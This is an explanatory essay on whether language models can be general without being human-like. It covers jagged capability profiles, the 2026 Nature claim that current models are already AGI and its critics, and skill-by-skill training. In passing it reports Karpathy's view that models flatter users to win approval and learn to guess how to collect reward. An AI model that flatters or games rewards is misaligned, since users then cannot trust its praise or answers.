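# Whether language models can become generally intelligent without becoming human-like

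## What it means to be general without being human-like

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and is then trained to answer questions, reason and act. The leading models of 2026 also accept images and use software tools. They translate, write programs and solve hard mathematics, a range that once seemed to require general intelligence, but their strengths and weaknesses do not match any person's. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026) cites Stanford researchers who point out that models can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still cannot reliably tell the time.

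Some researchers think language models are already general, though not in the way people are. Others think developers have added the models' abilities skill by skill, and that these abilities extend only roughly as far as the training. Still others doubt that "general intelligence" is defined well enough to say whether a machine has it. The debate often goes wrong early because people use "general" and "human-like" as if they meant the same thing.

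### How developers make a language model

The first and broadest stage is pretraining. Developers collect a very large body of mostly human-made data, chiefly text, and have the network predict what comes next in one stretch of it after another. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual continuation and slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. Nobody programs grammar or chemistry into the network, but it has to learn some chemistry to predict chemistry textbooks well.

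A pretrained model can continue almost any document but makes a poor assistant. As the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) recounts in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, laboratories had for some years followed pretraining with two fairly short stages, one in which the model imitates sample answers and one in which people's ratings steer it. In 2025, a much longer stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became standard. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the result (by comparing a final answer, say, or running code), and training makes whatever led to a good score more likely. No one has to show the model how to reason. Karpathy reports that models learned to break problems into intermediate steps because doing so earned reward, and he credits this stage with most of the year's progress. The stage also made the models uneven, with ability that "spikes", in Karpathy's word,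 near the fields where a program can check the answer.

A model by itself only turns an input into an output. To work through a long task, it needs a harness, the software around it. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness's jobs include controlling what input the model receives, which tools it may call, where to keep intermediate results and when to stop. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness.

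In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing a model together with its harness, the software around it, because developers often keep the parts secret and the parts may not separate cleanly. They concede that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A claim that a model can or cannot do a task is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the software used with the model.

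### Two properties that come apart

Generality is how wide a range of tasks a system can do or learn to do, including tasks nobody prepared it for. Human-likeness is how closely its way of doing them resembles a person's. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between human-level and human-like systems. A human-level system gets as many answers right as people do, while a human-like one also makes the same sorts of mistakes, is unsure about the same questions, and varies in its answers as a population of people does.

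High scores can be evidence against human-likeness. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine common benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on topics such as irony, morals and social situations. Participants agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time on average, but only 45% of the time on a benchmark about whether a remark is supportive, where guessing would give 50%. A model with a perfect score on that benchmark would answer differently from most people.

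A system can be general, human-like, both, or neither, and it is easy to find examples of three of these four combinations. A person is both. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017, is neither. It was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else.

Maia, a chess program, is human-like but narrow. It blunders where people blunder, but it cannot play even a similar game such as draughts. Ordinary chess engines look for the best move, but *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) trained Maia to predict the move a human player had made. It left out the usual search through future positions, which makes an engine stronger but made Maia's predictions worse. It also trained a separate version for each of several skill levels, and each version was best at predicting players of about its own level. Even in the worst pairing, where a version trained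 on strong players predicted the moves of weak ones, Maia was right 46% of the time, which equalled the best result of any conventional engine tested at any level.

The remaining kind of system would be general without being human-like, and people dispute whether any exists yet. The leading language models are the obvious candidates. Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania researcher who studies AI in the workplace, suggested in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 were a form of "Jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence), in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. Mollick meant that they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that it often took a human expert to know where to trust them. The objections are mostly to calling such systems general, since few people would dispute that they are unlike humans.

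### Three ways of being unlike people

A system can differ from people in its capability profile (its pattern of strengths and weaknesses across kinds of task), in its inner workings, or in how it acquired its abilities. It can differ in one of these respects and be human-like in another.

To describe inner workings, Ying and colleagues borrow a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who held that one can describe any information-processing system by the problem it solves, the representations and steps it uses, or its physical make-up. A machine can resemble people in only one of these ways. For example, the chess program Maia makes moves that look human, but *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) notes that it does not explicitly model the thinking behind human decisions.

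Millière (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, thinks a non-human method does not disqualify the result, and coins the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a competence merely because the strategy behind it is not a human one. This seems right, since a pocket calculator adds in binary and nobody concludes that it cannot add. But the method can still matter indirectly. If a model reaches right answers by a shortcut that works only on familiar problems, there is good reason to expect it to fail on unfamiliar ones. The objection is then to the limited range of the ability, not to the method being non-human.

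In *The space of minds*, Karpathy argues that language models have a different kind of intelligence from animals because of their origins. Animals evolved in environments where failing at almost any task could mean death, which pushed them towards all-round competence. Language models were shaped by imitating human text, by rewards on particular sets of problems, and by the approval of users. A model does not die if it cannot count the letters in "strawberry", so there is much less pressure to fix that weakness. Karpathy adds that this intelligence is confusing because it learned from human writing.

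This explains well why gaps might appear, but it gives less reason to expect them to last. Evolution did not select our ancestors for their ability to do algebra, yet people can learn it, so the abilities evolution did select for evidently carried over to other tasks. Knowing how models originated is not enough to tell whether training on text and checkable problems carries over in the same way.

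Burnell and colleagues' framework measures a system's capability profile, meaning what it can accomplish across ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. They deliberately leave out methods and origins.

### The same average, different profiles

Suppose two systems and a typical adult take eight tests, each with a maximum of 100. All the scores are invented.

| Task | System A | System B | Typical adult |
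|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | 62 | 98 | 20 |
| Writing a program | 58 | 95 | 15 |
| Translating a contract | 60 | 92 | 30 |
| Summarising a report | 64 | 90 | 60 |
| Reading a clock face | 61 | 45 | 98 |
| Counting objects in a photograph | 57 | 30 | 92 |
| Picking up a new card game | 59 | 20 | 80 |
| Remembering a client's wishes from last month | 59 | 10 | 85 |
| **Average** | 60 | 60 | 60 |
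| **Minimum** | 57 | 10 | 15 |
| **Tasks at 50 or more** | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| **Tasks at 70 or more** | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Systems A and B are equally general by average score, but System A is far more general by lowest score. If we count the tasks on which each system scores above a threshold, System A is more general at a threshold of 50 and System B at a threshold of 70. Counting is still a natural approach. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out a scheme by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that ranks AI agents on five levels of generality by how many domains of human cognitive work they have mastered. Level four requires a majority of domains, and level five requires all of them. An agent's level therefore depends on what counts as mastery.

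The problem with the average is that very high scores in some areas can offset very low scores in others. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, calls this compensability and proposes a way to reduce it gradually. The method raises each score to a power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. Lowering p gives low scores more weight. The result is the ordinary average at p = 1, the geometric mean at p = 0, and the harmonic mean at p = −1, and it approaches the lowest score when p is far below zero. Across these four cases, System B's score falls from 60 to 46, 32, and finally 10, while System A's hardly changes.

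Real models have shown the same collapse. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scored OpenAI's GPT-5 on ten broad abilities and reported an average of 58%. Fourati recalculated this as 16% using the geometric mean and about zero using the harmonic mean, chiefly because GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. (Even the 16% depends on Fourati replacing that zero with a tiny positive number. A true geometric mean would also be zero.) Fourati concludes that the average makes uneven systems look better than they are. One could equally conclude that the strict measures are too strict, since a single zero cancels the other nine scores. Fourati accepts this too and settles on a score that averages over the range from −1 to 1, on which GPT-5 gets 24%.

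The typical adult in the last column is a reason to be cautious about judging generality by the minimum score. Most adults cannot program, so the adult's minimum on this list is 15, barely above System B's, yet few people would call the adult narrow. One reason is that the list is arbitrary, and replacing the programming test with tying shoelaces would change the ranking. Formal definitions of intelligence also have to decide which tasks count and how heavily. The more important reason is that the adult could take a programming course. A table of present scores leaves out what a system could learn to do, which is half of what generality means.

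Comparing a system with real people also requires deciding which people to use. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education, and would place each system on the human distribution for each faculty. One of their milestones is scoring above the median person on all ten faculties. This is effectively a minimum rule, because a system that falls short on any one faculty fails. It is also demanding, since at most half of the sample could meet it, and in practice surely fewer would.

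### Where "jaggedness" comes from

Researchers call systems like System B jagged because their performance differs greatly between tasks that people find similar or equally hard. The observation is older than language models, and in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec remarked that high-level reasoning was easier for machines than basic perception.

The word "jagged" came into use through *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a field experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues. It appeared as a working paper in September 2023 and in *Organization Science* in 2026. The paper describes the limit of AI's ability as an uneven line, with some tasks inside it and others outside, even though they look about equally hard. Consultants who used GPT-4 on tasks inside the line completed more of them, faster and to a higher standard. On tasks outside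 it, consultants who used the AI were less likely to answer correctly, according to a summary by the Center for Engaged Learning.

The phrase "jagged intelligence" comes from a post by Karpathy on 25 July 2024. He gave the example of models that solved complex mathematical problems but had given 9.11 as larger than 9.9. Within minutes Mollick replied with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy acknowledged that the word "jagged" might have come from there. O'Toole (2026) traces the exchange in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list.

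*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), another paper from Google DeepMind, always defines jaggedness relative to people, whose abilities are also uneven. A model counts as smooth if it is strong and weak at the same tasks as people. Morris and colleagues take a model's score on each task, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation, capping extreme values. The jaggedness index is the spread of the resulting numbers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above expert humans on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below the human average on a set of visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.5. Two tasks are far too few to judge the model, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only as an illustration.

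A model that beat people by the same margin in every area would score zero on this index. System A would not, because it performs evenly across areas where the typical adult has strengths and weaknesses, so its profile also differs from a human one. Closing a model's worst gaps could therefore make its profile even without making it human-like.

Some writers also use "jagged" for unevenness within one kind of task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that are very good on average but still hard to rely on, because a small change in phrasing or format can turn a success into a failure. In both uses, the word only describes the unevenness. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) points out that calling a failure jagged does not explain it, because in a large system nobody usually knows which intermediate steps a task requires or whether the model carries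 them out.

### Deep and contingent worlds

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even if their abilities are uneven. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, offers two possible explanations in its essay *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

In the deep world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only improve that ability, and doing so makes the model better at everything. In the contingent world, models can have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes separate work. Developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

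AlphaGo fits the contingent world, because enormous effort produced mastery of one game and no skill at anything else. Early language models seemed to fit the deep world better. Developers trained them only to predict the next piece of fairly unselected text from the web, and the models overtook specialised systems on one language task after another.

Benchmark scores look much the same whether a model's skills improve through a common ability or through separate efforts funded by a common budget. A developer with more money, data and computing power than last year can work on mathematics, coding and image reading separately and release a model that is better at all three. Similarly, a university with a growing endowment can rise in the rankings for both chemistry and history without its chemists teaching history. An analyst who has only the scores will find one strong common trend in either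 case.

Karpathy adds a reason to distrust benchmarks in particular. A benchmark is almost by definition a set of tasks with checkable answers, which reinforcement learning requires, so developers can build training tasks close to whatever the benchmarks cover. Scores then rise whether or not the model improves at tasks the benchmarks don't cover.

Deep and contingent worlds differ in how progress affects tasks that nobody trained the model for. Researchers call a task in distribution if it resembles what the model met in training, and out of distribution if it does not. In a deep world, progress extends to out-of-distribution tasks without further investment, while in a contingent world each gain requires its own investment to bring the tasks into distribution. Models in a contingent world need not stay narrow in the everyday sense. Epoch AI doubts that there is any limit in principle to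 how much developers could put in distribution, but breadth would keep growing only as long as the investment did.

Models could turn out human-like or not in either world. A model with a single deep ability could still have a very strange profile of strengths and weaknesses. In a contingent world, developers could, with enough patience, train in every skill that people have and produce a model that looks like a person on every test. Intermediate cases are also possible, and perhaps likelier than either extreme. In these, skills within a family would improve together, but gains in one family would carry over little to others.

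Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into the training data and checking whether scores on it follow the general trend. But outsiders do not know what the models saw in training, so they cannot say what would count as unusual.

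## The view that language models are already general in a non-human way

In February 2026 *Nature* published an invited opinion article titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argue that it does, and that the best language models already count as AGI. Erika Johnson reports in an article for the University of California that they regard machine intelligence as "alien" rather than human-like, and try to separate what intelligence requires from traits humans have only because of how they evolved.

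### The argument

Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence, and set aside the view that nobody does as too remote from most discussion of AI. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosophy news site Daily Nous' post about their article, Kenny Easwaran says he thinks this is the important step and doubts that Alan Turing would have taken it.

They begin with a common informal definition, that a generally intelligent system can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and refine it into breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means doing well in those domains, not just engaging with them superficially. Since any exact threshold would be arbitrary, they rely on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and a pocket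 calculator, which lacks it however well it calculates.

On this account, a generally intelligent system need not be perfect, because few people have perfect knowledge even of their own field. It need not master everything, because no individual does. It need not work like a human brain, which is only one kind of cognitive architecture. It also need not be superintelligent, because that requirement would exclude every human. Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too."

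This view depends most on the claim that general intelligence does not require mastery of every task. By that standard, a model can be general even if it misreads a clock, just as an adult can be generally intelligent without being able to program. But people's gaps are mostly things they have not yet learned, and the claim is less convincing when a system cannot close a gap by learning.

Chen and colleagues then turn to evidence. We do not look inside other people's heads to check that they understand, they point out, but infer it from conversation and problem-solving, and they want to judge machines in the same way. No single test decides the matter. They sort the evidence into three tiers:

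- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation. In Turing's test of 1950, a machine has to pass as human in a text conversation. Johnson mentions a result from March 2025 in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
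- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make.

They claimed only that the models of early 2026 met the first two tiers. They thought this was enough because we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, without requiring achievements such as an olympiad medal.

This last step is weaker than it looks. We can credit people with general intelligence on slight evidence because we already know so much about people. Someone who can prove a theorem can almost certainly read a clock, so one impressive ability is evidence of hundreds of others. A model's abilities do not go together in the same way, so its medal is weaker evidence of what else it can do. Tim Maudlin makes a related point at Daily Nous. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that many people have been making imitation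 fruit. Maudlin considers a stricter standard for machines a proper use of what we know about their origins, not a bias.

Chen and colleagues could respond by testing more widely. If we can infer little about one ability from another, we can measure each one directly, and their case already rests on accumulated evidence. But wider testing still covers only the abilities somebody has thought to test.

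### Things that models may lack

A common objection is that language models have no world model, meaning no internal representation of their physical surroundings. Chen and colleagues answer that a system has a world model if it can work out what would happen under other conditions. A system that can predict what would happen to a full glass if someone tilted the table has one, at least for glasses and tables. Ali Hasan comments that this answer conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room, which Chen and colleagues' article does not address. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but follows written rules for matching symbols, and so gives correct answers without understanding them. But Searle's argument is about understanding, and the person could have a rulebook for every subject, so the argument gives no reason to think that a system without understanding must have a narrow range.

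Chen and colleagues concede that models do not form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically act only when a user starts a task. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as giving accurate answers but only when asked. Will Conner finds this argument much too quick. Conner thinks it plausible that a generally intelligent system must transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations, and pursue them adaptively. The oracle comparison is a fair reply about goals, since a system that waits for questions could still answer questions about anything. But it does not address transfer, which seems to be a reasonable requirement.

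Chen and colleagues also argue that intelligence does not require a body. They point out that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Daniel Story replies that the article's own definition refers to tasks humans can do, some of which involve movement, so the alien might be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent. Chen and colleagues could answer that the words "almost all" in their definition allow for exceptions. They also note that nobody considers humans less intelligent because we can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can. Conner adds that the usual argument for embodiment is about feedback from an environment, which Hawking had. A coding agent also gets such feedback, in a limited way, when it runs its program and reads the error message.

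Models also "hallucinate", presenting falsehoods as fact. Chen and colleagues reply that this is becoming less common, and that people have false memories and perceptual illusions that they also assert confidently. Elisa Freschi objects that models make completely different kinds of mistakes. Another commenter observes that a philosophy professor can say roughly where an answer may be shaky, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. Some experimental support comes from a comparison that Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus describe in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final classifications often matched. But where the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while models tended to classify confidently even when the input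 flagged the uncertainty. This is good evidence that models are unlike people. It shows less about how many kinds of task models can do, although users who cannot predict a model's errors will trust it with fewer kinds of task.

The hardest objection for Chen and colleagues concerns learning. Children learn concepts from a few examples, while models need enormous amounts of data. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays just as well as one who took a single year. That is true of chess once it has been learned, but generality includes learning tasks that nobody prepared the system for, and a system that needs ten years' worth of examples for each new game will not learn many games. A better reply, found in the reader comments on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, is that models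 can learn in context, picking up a new pattern from the prompt without further training. How far this ability extends is an empirical question, which tests of unfamiliar games such as ARC-AGI-3 are meant to answer.

### Anthropocentric bias

Chen and colleagues suspect that some of these objections come from anthropocentric bias. Millière and Charles Rathkopf define this bias more carefully, roughly as holding a model to human standards without justification and refusing to accept that a genuine competence could differ from ours.

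Millière and Rathkopf distinguish performance, how well a system does on a task, from competence, its capacity to do well under ideal conditions. Researchers are used to the idea that a model can perform well without competence, perhaps because it memorised the answers. They complain that researchers seldom consider that a model might be competent but perform badly, although psychologists routinely consider this with people. A student, for example, may know the material but fail a test because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf call the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of ability "auxiliary oversight".

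One of their examples concerns sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. An experiment in 2022 found that people were better than language models at matching a verb to its distant subject, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, which the models had not. In 2023 Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, and models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had faced.

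Too little computation can have the same effect. A model that has to answer immediately may fail at a problem it would solve after writing out intermediate steps. A network can also contain a correct method but perform poorly because something else interferes with it. In one study of modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), a network had already formed a general procedure, but answers it had memorised earlier still lowered its score.

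Other cases are harder to judge. Models matched or beat average human performance on letter-string analogies, puzzles that ask how to change MNO if ABC becomes ABE. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting, which models did badly unless they had a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the gap. Perhaps it does, but people also have to count to solve these puzzles, and they manage. If defenders of the view can always blame a failure on some other weakness, no failure will count as evidence that models are narrow.

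As a safeguard, Millière and Rathkopf look inside the network for the mechanism. They accept that research has to begin with human abilities, but they use these as a guide to what to look for, not as a condition of competence. Their position is more demanding than that of Chen and colleagues, who think behaviour is enough. Millière and Rathkopf would count a network that has learned a general but non-human method of addition as competent, but not a giant table of memorised sums, even if both gave the same answers on a test.

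### Imitation and ability

Maudlin uses a similar table against the *Nature* article. In principle, a large enough table could store a suitable reply to anything a person might type, and nobody would call it intelligent. When another commenter asks whether any performance could be good enough to change this verdict, Maudlin says no. The example shows that good output does not logically guarantee intelligence. It is a weaker objection to real models, because such a table might have to be larger than the visible universe, and language models evidently work in some other way. Maudlin replies that language models prove an unintelligent system can be much smaller than that, but this assumes that they are unintelligent.

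In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) argues that the definition is circular if "cognitive" tasks are those that require intelligence, and too broad because a mere simulation of intelligence would satisfy it. He also objects that it lists things that intelligence makes possible, such as science, instead of describing intelligence itself. For Feser, intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He compares AI developers to stage magicians, whose methods can only produce a more convincing illusion.

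Chen and colleagues could easily fix the circularity by dropping the word "cognitive" and listing the tasks. The complaint about simulation is more fundamental, but it has little to do with generality. Feser expects developers to work around the failures that show a model is only simulating, so the theory does not predict that there is any kind of task models will never do. A simulation that could do every task would still be as general as a person in the sense that matters here.

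In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) makes the more practical objection that developers optimise models to produce language that looks thoughtful, and that it is circular to build a system to pass a test and then treat its passing as a discovery. This is a good objection to the Turing-test tier, but it has less force where success does not depend on a reader's impression. Salvaggio accepts this for programming, where code either runs or does not, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

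Marcus and his co-authors, who also published a short reply in *Nature*, say that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and that Chen and colleagues have weakened it to success on tests for which developers can train. Pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people could do so with photographs they had never seen, but this does not show that they could reason flexibly about anything else. Marcus and his co-authors also cite economic evidence, including Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI automation would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Chen and colleagues reply that profitability may result from general intelligence but does not define it. They have no comparable answer to the objection illustrated by the pigeons, that a system could pass many separate tests by using many separate skills.

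*Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the term "AGI" because it suggests superintelligence and science-fiction robots. Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude superintelligence, so the disagreement on this point seems to be mostly about the word.

### Ghosts and animals

Bergen admits that nobody can explain in detail how a process so unlike human learning produced the models' abilities. In his essays of late 2025, Karpathy suggests why the result should be strange. In an interview that Willison (2025) quotes in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he says that developers are building "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals, because they train models to imitate what humans have put on the internet instead of rerunning evolution.

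In *The space of minds*, Karpathy distinguishes animals from language models mainly by their optimisation pressures, meaning what evolution or training rewards. Animals had to survive in a dangerous world and reproduce, which gave them fear, disgust and a drive for status. Many also had to live in groups, so they devote much of their brains to dealing with allies and rivals. Language models tend to guess what task they face and how to collect the reward because of reinforcement learning, and they flatter users because they are selected for user approval. Karpathy also notes that animals keep learning, while a deployed model starts each time from the same fixed weights. But Karpathy considers the optimisation pressures most important because they determine where each kind of mind ends up with further optimisation.

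On this view, people will keep predicting a model's behaviour wrongly if they picture it as an animal, and will do better if they understand the pressures on it. For instance, a user who knows that the model is under pressure to win approval will discount its praise.

The same list also includes a point against the view that models are already general. If animals were under more pressure to be competent all round, as Karpathy says, then training produces less general minds than evolution did. One could reply that predicting human text also requires broad competence, since people write about nearly everything. But that pressure is less strict, because the penalty for failing at any one part of the task is slight.

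Karpathy did not think that AGI had arrived. In the October 2025 interview, he expected it to take about a decade before agents could do the work of an employee or intern. He also complained that coding agents kept misunderstanding a program called nanochat because it departed from the way code online is usually written. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, but his complaint still illustrates how a mind formed by imitation might fail, by mistaking something unusual for the more familiar thing it resembles.

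Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, says that further training may make language models, which he calls ghosts, more like animals, or that they may stay permanently different, as planes differ from birds. The analogy fits both the strengths and the weaknesses of the models, since planes fly faster and farther than birds but cannot land on a branch. A commenter at Leiter Reports offers a less flattering analogy, in which engineers fire a projectile from a huge cannon, compare its path with a bird's, and announce that they have achieved flight.

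### The superhuman tier after autumn 2026

When the *Nature* article appeared, the evidence for the superhuman tier was thin. Models had helped solve some of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But a paper quoted at Leiter Reports called these low-hanging fruit that the right expert could easily have solved, and several supposedly new solutions turned out to be in the literature already. Marcus and his co-authors, citing the mathematician Terence Tao, attributed such results mainly to rapid search and the recombination of existing techniques. Another commenter at Leiter Reports saw no reason to expect original proofs at all, arguing that language models can interpolate between examples but not extrapolate beyond them.

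Original proofs arrived within the year. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard, which means that no fast algorithm can do it if the usual assumptions of the field hold. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof contains a completely new construction. It is hard to call such a construction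 a recombination of existing ideas without saying the same of all mathematics.

Some other results fit the older description better. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank of an elliptic curve, a measure of how rich its rational solutions are, from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, as *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) explains. Credit for the Navier–Stokes proof is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If people supplied the central idea, the agents' achievement was less original, though still very large.

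Together, these results put AI in the superhuman tier for mathematics. They are also as strong as any evidence could be against the charge of imitation, because a computer can check a proof regardless of how persuasive it sounds. They make the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation seem less useful too. Another commenter at Leiter Reports had already pointed out that in spaces with very many dimensions, like those in which networks represent data, almost any new input counts as extrapolation.

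Mathematical results are weaker evidence of generality. Mathematics is much broader than Go, and a system that handles both fluid equations and the theory of computation is more general than AlphaGo. But a program can score proofs, so reinforcement learning should make models unusually strong at mathematics, whether or not it makes them strong at anything else. We can't infer much from that success about whether the same model can deal with an upset customer or remember what a client wanted last month.

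It is also unclear which AI systems should be compared with which people or groups. Chen and colleagues measure models against individual humans, but 10,000 agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 agent-hours, about a century of continuous work. A research institute might be a fairer comparison. One reader of their article asks what "it" refers to when we ask whether it is intelligent, since no natural fact determines whether two conversations with a chatbot involve one system or two. That seems too sceptical for a single model with fixed weights, which we can test like any other machine. But the question is legitimate for a large team of agents, because a team can cover many fields without any of its members being general.

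Even if AI passed the superhuman tier in every field, that would not settle whether we live in a deep or a contingent world. The tiers measure what a system can do, and developers could reach all of them by working on one field at a time.

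## The view that breadth is added one skill at a time

Many researchers think developers have made most of their recent progress by working on one field at a time. On this view, a language model is a wide collection of trained skills, and the collection grows when somebody pays to extend it. These researchers doubt that skill in one field brings much skill in another, but they don't deny what the models can do, and several expect rapid progress.

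### How developers add a skill

During pretraining, developers hardly had to choose what to teach, because they used all the data there was, and more data made a model better at nearly everything. For reinforcement learning, they have to pick the tasks. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made this point in November 2025 in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever has heard that all the companies have teams that build new environments, which are simulated settings where a model can practise. He suspects that these teams often take their ideas from benchmarks, because everyone wants a new model to look good on release.

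Andrew Ng describes the work in more detail in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. If a developer wants a model to use a certain programming language, or to talk sensibly about a niche in healthcare or finance, researchers may have to find or generate a large amount of text on the subject, then clean, deduplicate and paraphrase it. Teaching a model to use a web browser is even more laborious, because researchers have to build many environments that each cover a narrow set of tasks. Ng agrees that language models are far more general than earlier programs that predicted house prices or played one game. But he thinks people are more general still, since they can handle a wider range of tasks after reading and practising far less.

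An industry now supplies this material. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) mentions companies that build environments for navigating a browser or making financial models in Excel. He also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes rising benchmark scores partly to billions of dollars spent on experts who write questions and worked answers aimed at the abilities the benchmarks test. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. A model may have seen many finished spreadsheets without seeing how an analyst builds one, and Forethought calls this kind of gap a lack of data coverage.

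If models improve this way, their strengths and weaknesses depend partly on what developers bought. Karpathy's account of uneven training pressure also predicts gaps, but the purchasing account predicts more specifically that a field nobody pays for will stay weak while the fields around it improve.

Patel thinks the spending shows that developers expect models to keep generalising poorly. People don't rehearse every piece of software they might need, and a model that could learn on the job wouldn't have to either. An automated AI researcher also wouldn't need to be good at PowerPoint. One reply is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks most jobs depend too much on company-specific knowledge for this to work.

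The reply seems stronger than Patel allows. Law firms teach contract drafting to clever graduates who could eventually work it out themselves. The spending shows that direct training is currently the cheapest way to get a skill, which could be true even if quite a lot of skill carries over from one task to another.

The slow progress in computer use is better evidence. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel asks why models improved so much more slowly at operating websites and applications than at coding, although a program can easily check whether an agent ordered the right item. He argues that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that developers can run it thousands of times from the same starting point. Coding is grindable because developers can give a thousand agents identical copies of a repository. Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents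 going through its checkout, so developers have to build imitations of shops, Slack and Gmail, which takes a lot of labour.

If one underlying ability drove all progress, computer use should have improved along with coding. Patel mentions other possible reasons for the lag, such as the shortage of good image and video data in pretraining. He also expects computer use to improve greatly once coding agents can build the imitation websites themselves. In that case, better coding would lead to better computer use without any skill carrying over inside the model.

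### The two students

In the November interview, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this the most fundamental problem. His example was a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, apologises, and then brings back the first while fixing the second. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, but he meant his claim to apply beyond coding.

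Sutskever asks us to imagine two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agree that the second student will probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every existing competition problem and then generate variations.

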